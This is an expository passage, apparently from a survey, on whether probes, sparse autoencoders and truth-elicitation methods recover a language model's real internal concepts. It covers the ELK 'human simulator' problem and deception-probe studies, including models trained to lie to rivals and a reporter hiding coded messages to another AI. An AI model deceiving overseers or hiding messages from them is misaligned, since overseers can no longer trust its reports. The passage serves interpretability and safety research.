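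where $\mu_m$ is the $m$th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. It measures how much the logits vary in the weakest of the $m$ directions. With two activations, $\mu_2 = 4$ and $d^2 = 0.4$, the correlation is at least 0.95. With $d^2 = 8$ the bound is zero and so guarantees nothing.

A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some $\tau$, where $\tau$ is less than a third:

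$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ about 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 nats would allow a squared logit distance of over 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ cannot be improved by much, so the bound is of little use for language models.

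They tested the difference with *distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Some students minimised the KL divergence and others the logit distance. The table covers two of the datasets. One is synthetic and has seven classes, and the other is CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes.

| Data | Student minimises | Class accuracy (%) | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
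|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Squared logit distance | 99.9 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3 | 0.763 |

On the synthetic data, students trained on logits and students trained on KL divergence were both nearly always right, but they arranged the classes differently. The teacher and a student trained on logits both placed class 1 beside classes 2 and 6, while a student trained on KL divergence placed class 1 beside other classes.

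A third dataset contained pictures of birds, each labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher learned both. Linear probes on the KL students identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance (3 per cent), although these students classified the birds more accurately than the logit students. Probes on students trained on absolute logit differences came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. On this dataset and the synthetic one, the logit students finished with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. The experiments did not include language models.

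### Earlier layers

Researchers often probe middle layers, which affect the predictions through many nonlinear steps. Nelson and colleagues extend identifiability to these layers under a condition on the rest of the network. Let $g$ be the part of the network from the middle layer to the output. If $g$ preserved all distances, any two texts would be as far apart in the middle layer as in the output. Two such models with the same outputs would then have the same distances between texts in their middle layers, so those layers could differ only by a *rigid* transformation, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift.

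Their theorem allows $g$ to stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to $1+L$. The middle layers then agree, up to a rigid transformation, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The square root makes this a strict requirement. A distortion of 1 per cent allows an error of $0.14\,c\Delta$, and a distortion of 10 per cent allows $0.46\,c\Delta$.

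No finite $L$ works if the later layers don't use some of the information in the middle layer, because they then map different activations to the same output. The condition therefore excludes the unused coordinates that make probing hard to interpret. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, though they note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. Nobody knows how closely large language models meet the condition.

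They also prove that independent component analysis can remove most of the remaining rotation, so that separately trained networks agree on individual coordinates up to order and sign. In their experiments with autoencoders, regularisation changed the agreement between training runs in a way consistent with the theory. Existing pretrained models also agreed closely, and independent component analysis resolved much of the linear ambiguity between them. When they applied it to a network trained on microscope pictures of cells, it separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, which improved predictions on new data. This result comes closer to structural identifiability, since biologists know which batch each picture came from and can use that to check the separation.

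### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

If predictions fix the last layer only up to a linear map, a probe's success should not depend on which of the equivalent coordinates the network uses. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out which kinds of probe have this property. They allow the output layer to have biases, which add an unknown shift to the linear map and make it *affine*. They prove that if a family of continuous probes is closed under addition and scaling, has finitely many free parameters and is unaffected by affine changes of coordinates, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

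Degree 2 is useful when a property depends on how two others combine. A verb agrees with its subject if both are singular or both are plural, so neither word's number alone is enough to determine agreement. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on subjects and verbs in Pythia, a family of small language models, and combined the probes' scores to predict agreement. For the model with 410 million parameters, a linear combination had an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.955 for a simple quadratic one.

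A probe limited to a few terms chosen in the original coordinates can fail when the coordinates change. In one simulation, such a probe failed completely after an affine change of coordinates, while a full quadratic probe could be converted exactly to the new coordinates. A claim that a single neuron represents a concept has the same weakness, since an equally good model may spread the concept over many neurons.

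Lee and Kondor also moved probes from one language model to another. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B to detect features such as toxic text, then ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and Mistral-7B, a model from another company, to learn a linear map between their activations. The map covered only directions that at least one probe uses. The table shows AUC, with a random-weight network as a control.

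| Concept | Qwen | Moved to Mistral | Moved to random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Qwen and Mistral make different predictions, so the exact theorem does not guarantee that a probe moved from Qwen will work on Mistral. The sentiment probe lost hardly any of its value in the move, but the probe for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) lost most of it. Without labels for Mistral, an engineer who moved both probes would have no direct way to tell which had worked.

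Lee and Kondor suggest checking how much of a concept's direction lies within the span of the probes. In one experiment, none of the probes covered privacy violations, and almost none of that concept's direction lay within their span. The restricted map gave an AUC of only 0.68 on Mistral, while a map between the full sets of activations gave 0.93. Lee and Kondor prefer the restricted map because its limits are known in advance, but in this case an engineer relying on it would have rejected a monitor that worked.

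### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a harder task than probes because they must find individual concepts without labels. If a sparse set of features reproduces one model's activations exactly, the same features with transformed directions reproduce the activations of any linearly equivalent model. But real autoencoders reproduce activations only approximately, and a linear map can greatly enlarge small errors. Sparse autoencoders trained on two models with identical predictions may therefore find different features.

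Sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random seed, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent than others. A feature that appears in only one run may still be useful for describing or steering the model, but it is hard to argue that it is one of the model's basic units.

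Mueller and colleagues had found that steering a model by increasing the best feature for one concept also changed other concepts. One possible explanation was that the features interfere in later layers. To test this, they increased two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case reported. The features therefore hardly interact, but each one changes several concepts by itself, so two features can act independently without giving separate control over two concepts.

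Mueller and colleagues offer a possible reason. Earlier work found that the features that best detect a concept in the input are almost never the ones that control it in the output, so features chosen for detection may be the wrong ones for steering.

### Natural latents

All these results compare vectors inside networks. John Wentworth and David Lorell study the more general case of any two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. Their theorem on *natural latents* gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of the other's.

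Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, two parts of what they observe. A latent variable *mediates* between the parts if the parts are independent given its value, so that it accounts for all the dependence between them. It is *redundant* if each part alone determines it. If Bob's variable $\Lambda_B$ mediates and Alice's variable $\Lambda_A$ is redundant, then $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$.

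Because Alice's variable is redundant, she can calculate it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone and get the same answer. Given Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two calculations are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. A natural variable is one that both mediates and is redundant. If both agents have natural variables, each is a function of the other.

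Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and flips it in two batches. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Alice's variable is which coin was picked, and Bob's is the coin and the result of the first flip. Both variables mediate between the batches. If the batches are long, Alice's is also redundant for practical purposes, and she can work it out from Bob's. Bob's is not redundant, because the second batch makes one result of the first flip more likely but does not determine it. The coin does not determine that result either, so Bob's variable is not a function of Alice's.

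With short batches, redundancy is only approximate, but the conclusion degrades gradually. Writing $H$ for entropy and $I$ for mutual information, a few lines of algebra give

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2).$$

A batch of five flips reduces the average uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to about 0.043 bits. Any variable that makes the two batches independent must therefore leave less than 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

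The clinic with two tests shows why mediation alone is not enough. Different accounts of the tests' accuracy fitted the same results. In each account, the disease mediates between the tests but neither test determines it, so the theorem does not guarantee that "disease" means the same thing in all of them.

For text, the language of a long document is a good candidate for a redundant variable, since either half reveals whether the document is in English or Italian. Any variable that accounts for everything the halves have in common must therefore also determine the language. But this may guarantee very little, because a complete copy of the first half is one such variable, and the language is a function of that copy because a reader can tell the language from the text. The theorem does not imply that the function is simple, or that a linear probe could find it.

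### Do trained models converge?

The theorems describe models with equal or very similar predictions, and real models may be more alike than their predictions require. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten language models of three architecture types, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of texts in a common set, it measured the distance between a model's next-token distribution after one text and its distribution after the other. When each model's pairs were ranked by this distance, the average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When the distances were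 measured between activations instead, the correlation was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for last layers.

The low figure for last layers is compatible with Roeder and colleagues' finding that last layers are the most alike, because the two results rest on different measures. Linear maps don't affect canonical correlation, but they can change the distances between activations, as the soup models showed. Picozzi confirmed this by applying random linear changes that left the predictions the same, and found that the agreement between activation distances fell steadily. Whether models seem to have converged therefore depends partly on what researchers compare.

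Measures that ignore linear maps can find similarity where there is none. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with 768 coordinates each, measured on 2,000 inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is about 0.38. This average rises in proportion to the number of coordinates, so wide networks can look more alike simply because they are wide. Roeder and colleagues reduced this effect by first discarding directions in which the activations varied little.

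The models in Picozzi's study did not make the same predictions. For pairs that shared a vocabulary, the median distance between their predictions for the same text was between 0.30 and 0.71, on a scale with a maximum of about 1.41. The models were much more alike in which texts they represented as similar than in what they predicted would come next. A probe for eight semantic categories, trained on one model and applied to another, was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent on the model it was trained on and 12.5 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that the models share more than a theorem about identical predictions could guarantee.

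But the models' similarities may come from their training data. Picozzi also trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages that had the same word frequencies but different rules for which word follows which. Changing the language changed the geometry of the predictions almost exactly as the rules implied, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. Networks trained on the same text therefore converged on its statistics. Large language models learn from overlapping sets of documents, so we should expect them to agree whether or not the documents are accurate.

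Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is more impressive. Picozzi found a rank correlation of 0.39 between the average geometry of two language models and that of a vision model that had never seen text. Most of the association remained after he controlled for how often words occur together. The models probably agree partly because photographs and sentences describe the same world. But people choose what to photograph and write about, so both sources can also reflect the same human interests and omissions.

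Even perfect convergence would recover only what the data determine. Networks trained on the pictures of squares at unknown distances could all agree on the ratio of width to distance, but none could work out the width. For language models, the data determine what people are likely to write. Picozzi found that larger models came closer to the words people chose when asked to complete a sentence. Most people complete "Lightning never strikes the same place" with "twice", so models that predict people well should agree on "twice", even though lightning often strikes tall buildings many times.

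## Truth probes trained on questions people can answer

A model that is good at predicting what people say will complete a popular saying about lightning whether or not the saying is true. Someone who wants to know the truth might train a probe for it instead of relying on the model's output. People can label only the statements whose truth they already know, but the probe would be most useful where they don't know the answer, for instance on a subject that the model understands better than they do. Truth is therefore a partly labelled variable, and the labelled examples are not a random sample, just as the measured pictures were not when the team measured only the easy ones.

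### Two reporters with the same loss

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera showed a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. The engineers therefore add a second head, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

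Training might produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* locates whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's activations and converts it into an answer. The *human simulator* uses the activations only to predict what the video will show, then answers as a person watching it would.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What would a viewer conclude? | Can people label it correctly? |
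|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | Yes |
| Theft behind a perfect screen | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters agree in the first two rows, so they have the same loss. A million more labelled videos would all belong to those rows, so they could not separate the reporters, just as more large squares and small discs cannot separate "square" from "large". Labelling doubtful cases as well would be worse, because people would label the third row "yes" and only the human simulator would match them.

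Christiano and colleagues judge each remedy by its worst case. They count a remedy as a failure if they can describe a plausible predictor for which training would still produce the human simulator. Their counterexamples therefore show that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

### Remedies and counterexamples

One group of remedies is meant to fill in the third row. A person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then record what really happened. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating a more careful viewer who checks for every trick people might think of. Such a reporter would still miss a theft that exploited physics nobody understands. AI assistants could perhaps teach people the physics, but training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the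 predictor did. A more speculative method, *imitative generalization*, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. The best such picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people who adopted it could not label anything.

Other remedies keep the labels and penalise some feature of the human simulator:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
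|---|---|---|
| Being complex | The simulator must contain a model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex still |
| Computing for a long time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people may be quick for the questions used in training |
| Using results the predictor computes late | A theft happens before the evidence of it appears | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
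| Working with many predictors | The simulator needs only the predicted video | It can check for one particular predictor and answer nonsensically for any other |
| Giving answers that don't fit together across situations | The simulator judges each video separately | It can learn to keep its answers consistent |

In the third counterexample, a thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible will therefore report that the diamond is safe.

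The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types, each with a counterexample. One proposal requires the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world does. Suppose a thief raises the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer each time, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly even though the sentences now describe a very different world. The direct translator's answers would then change less gradually than the human simulator's.

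Another proposal rewards answers that help a second AI system with some task, since true information should be useful. But the reporter could hide coded messages to the second system in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Despite the counterexamples, Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that some method works even in the worst case.

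### Searching for truth by consistency

If labels can mislead, one response is not to use any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and subtract the average activation of each group so that the words themselves don't separate the two versions. A linear probe then gives the versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), minimises the average of

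$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out answering 0.5 every time.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average over five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't specify which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have disrupted this model's answers rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

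Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero, even if the property is whether the question contains the letter "k". A thousand questions allow $2^{1000}$ such probes. A linear probe can't represent all of them, so the one that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

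Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance, at 50 per cent accuracy, in telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many runs of CCS instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the methods found her opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, then gave Alice's answers about companies and correct answers about everything else.

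These probes may not have detected a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature that only records whether the word "positive" appears twice would give the same result in the test with her stated opinion.

The consistency conditions may also explain little of CCS's original success. Burns and colleagues found that simply taking the direction in which the two versions of a question differ most gave 70.1 per cent accuracy, about a point less than CCS. That result suggests that truth is often prominent in the activations, but it doesn't help an engineer tell when something else is more prominent.

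### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) returned to training probes with labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, and tested how well the probes generalize. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In Bob's version of addition, for example, the first digit of the sum is one too high, so 25 + 31 = 66. They then fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

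They scored each probe by its AUC against the truth, relative to a floor and a ceiling. A probe trained to give Bob's answers set the floor, averaging 0.53, and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts set the ceiling, averaging 0.87. The best method, a labelled probe that sees both versions of each question, recovered 75 per cent of the gap, or an AUC of about 0.79. Its recovery ranged from 40 to 92 per cent across datasets, excluding two whose floor and ceiling were too close to compare. CCS recovered 54 per cent when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when fitted on all the questions, which is how its inventors meant people to use it.

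On Alice's questions, the true answer is also the one the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either the truth or the model's answer. The probes mostly followed the truth, at least in the middle layers, but the outcome was harder to predict in later layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on questions like those used in training. This rule needs no labels for Bob's questions.

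This result is encouraging, but the experiment only tests whether a probe can separate the truth from the model's output. It doesn't test for confusion with what a person would believe, because nobody who labelled the easy questions was fooled by a hard one. Training also rewarded the models for answering hard questions correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, whereas the vault's predictor is never rewarded for saying where the diamond is.

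### Truth and the expected answer

Later work has tested probes on models that deceive for a reason, with very uneven results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions detected other strategic deception with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.376 outside the training domain across four models trained with reinforcement learning, and Natarajan and colleagues reported an average of 0.374 for deception requested by a prompt. Both averages are worse than guessing, which could be taken to mean that the models had learned to hide the truth.

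Jayabahu shows that the training labels alone can produce such scores. In his game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe fitted only on conversations with allies receives the same labels whether its designer calls them "truth" or "required answer". In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe whose AUC for the truth is $a$ has an AUC of exactly $1-a$ for the required answer. A low AUC for the truth therefore doesn't show that the truth is missing.

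One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. Probes of its final layer fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1, so the bit was still readable. These probes had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may only have read a stored copy of it. In versions where the model had to infer the bit, no model lied reliably enough to test.

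In another experiment, Jayabahu varied the instructions that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Under one set of instructions, he tested two probes: a new one fitted under that set and an earlier one fitted under different instructions. Both classified every held-out conversation with allies correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the earlier one had an AUC of 0.986. An engineer who could check only conversations with allies would have no reason to prefer the earlier probe.

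Labelled conversations with rivals solve the problem here because the researcher chose the secret and therefore knows the correct labels. The corresponding examples in the vault are thefts that nobody noticed, so nobody could label them.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing truth against what a person expects. It presents true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", which makes the true statements the unexpected ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on these statements and on lies that flatter the user. Success on the five kinds of truth was therefore not evidence that the probes had separated truth from expectation. The poor performance doesn't show that they tracked expectation either, since that would require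 scores well below 0.5, as in Jayabahu's game.

A probe's training examples seem to matter more than its type. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data, which determines how well they separate lying from whatever else varied in the examples. For instance, a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on conversations. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains some probes on lies a model was told to tell and others on lies it told unprompted, then tests each on the other kind of lie. It also finds that a probe may detect deception through something in the model that doesn't control it.

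### Labels supplied by the model

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a language model's own judgement to label a whole set of examples at once. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it maximises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

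where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction might be two different answers to one sum that are both labelled "true". The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps others. Finally, the model is trained on the finished labels.

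Suppose there are 100 claims, and the model can predict each correct label from the others with probability 0.90. The first sum is then $100 \ln 0.90$, or about −10.5. Labelling every claim "true" might raise each probability to 0.99 and the sum to about −1, so the score also has to count contradictions. Labels for what most people believe might each have a probability of 0.95, which gives a sum of about −5.1. If people generally agree on one answer to each question, these labels are as free of contradictions as the correct ones, and ICM would give them a higher score.

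In practice, ICM with Llama models matched training on correct labels for checking mathematical solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, it did better than training on labels from individual people. The TruthfulQA result shows that ICM doesn't always settle on popular belief. But informed people know the answers to those questions, so the labels it found could equally be labels for what an informed person would say.

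Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote is a harder test for the human-simulator explanation. People were right 60 per cent of the time and ICM 80 per cent, the same as training on correct labels. If ICM had found what people would guess, it should have scored about 60 per cent. But bloggers often mention their sex, so the model's training data probably included many posts that revealed the author's sex. It is much less clear how training data would reveal tampering that nobody detected.

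Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't give the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favours mentioning the sun. Consistent with this, a theoretical study, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), proves that methods of this type succeed when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. It describes the procedure as semi-supervised, since pretraining supplies what the labels do not. This doesn't help much in the case of the vault, because a model that closely approximates what people write also approximates their mistakes.

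### Does training favour the truth?

The disagreement is about inductive bias, since nobody claims that the labels alone determine the answer. Optimists expect truth to be easier to learn because a model needs it for many purposes. For example, the vault's predictor already has to keep track of the diamond, so a truthful reporter only has to translate that information, whereas a human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Burns and colleagues' finding that truth is prominent supports this view, as does the success of Mallen and colleagues' probes on hard questions.

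The opposing argument is that the model may need a representation of human belief just as much. Farquhar and colleagues note that a language model can better predict text on the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A language model may therefore already contain the human simulator, and a reporter that uses it would have little left to learn. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short.

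Researchers could look for evidence for either side using questions that novices have labelled and experts can answer correctly, and a model that knows more than the novices. They could fit a probe only on questions that the novices got right, then test it on those they got wrong. If the probe agreed with the experts consistently across models, subjects and random seeds, that would be good evidence for the optimists. If it reliably repeated the novices' mistakes, it would be a human simulator. Scores near chance would support neither side. Even if the probe agreed with the experts, it might only be simulating an expert, and the vault needs a reporter that is right even when experts are wrong.

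The debate also assumes that a model has a single belief about each statement for a probe to find. Farquhar and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) as part of a debate over whether language models have beliefs. They report that the paper found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has identified truth. Farquhar and colleagues set aside the question of belief. They care that something in the model causes it to make successful predictions. Christiano and colleagues similarly look for a feature that helps the model predict well because it tracks the fact in question.

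A model could contain several quantities that partly fit this description. For instance, it might represent whether a statement is true ($t$), whether the user expects it ($e$) and whether the character it is playing would assert it ($s$), each as 0 or 1. If all three agree on every labelled statement, then any weighted average

$$at + be + cs, \qquad a + b + c = 1,$$

fits the labels perfectly. With equal weights, a true statement that the user doesn't expect and the character would deny gets a score of one third, so the probe calls it false. With $a = 0.6$ and the rest shared equally, the probe calls it true. The two probes give the same score to every statement that anyone has labelled.
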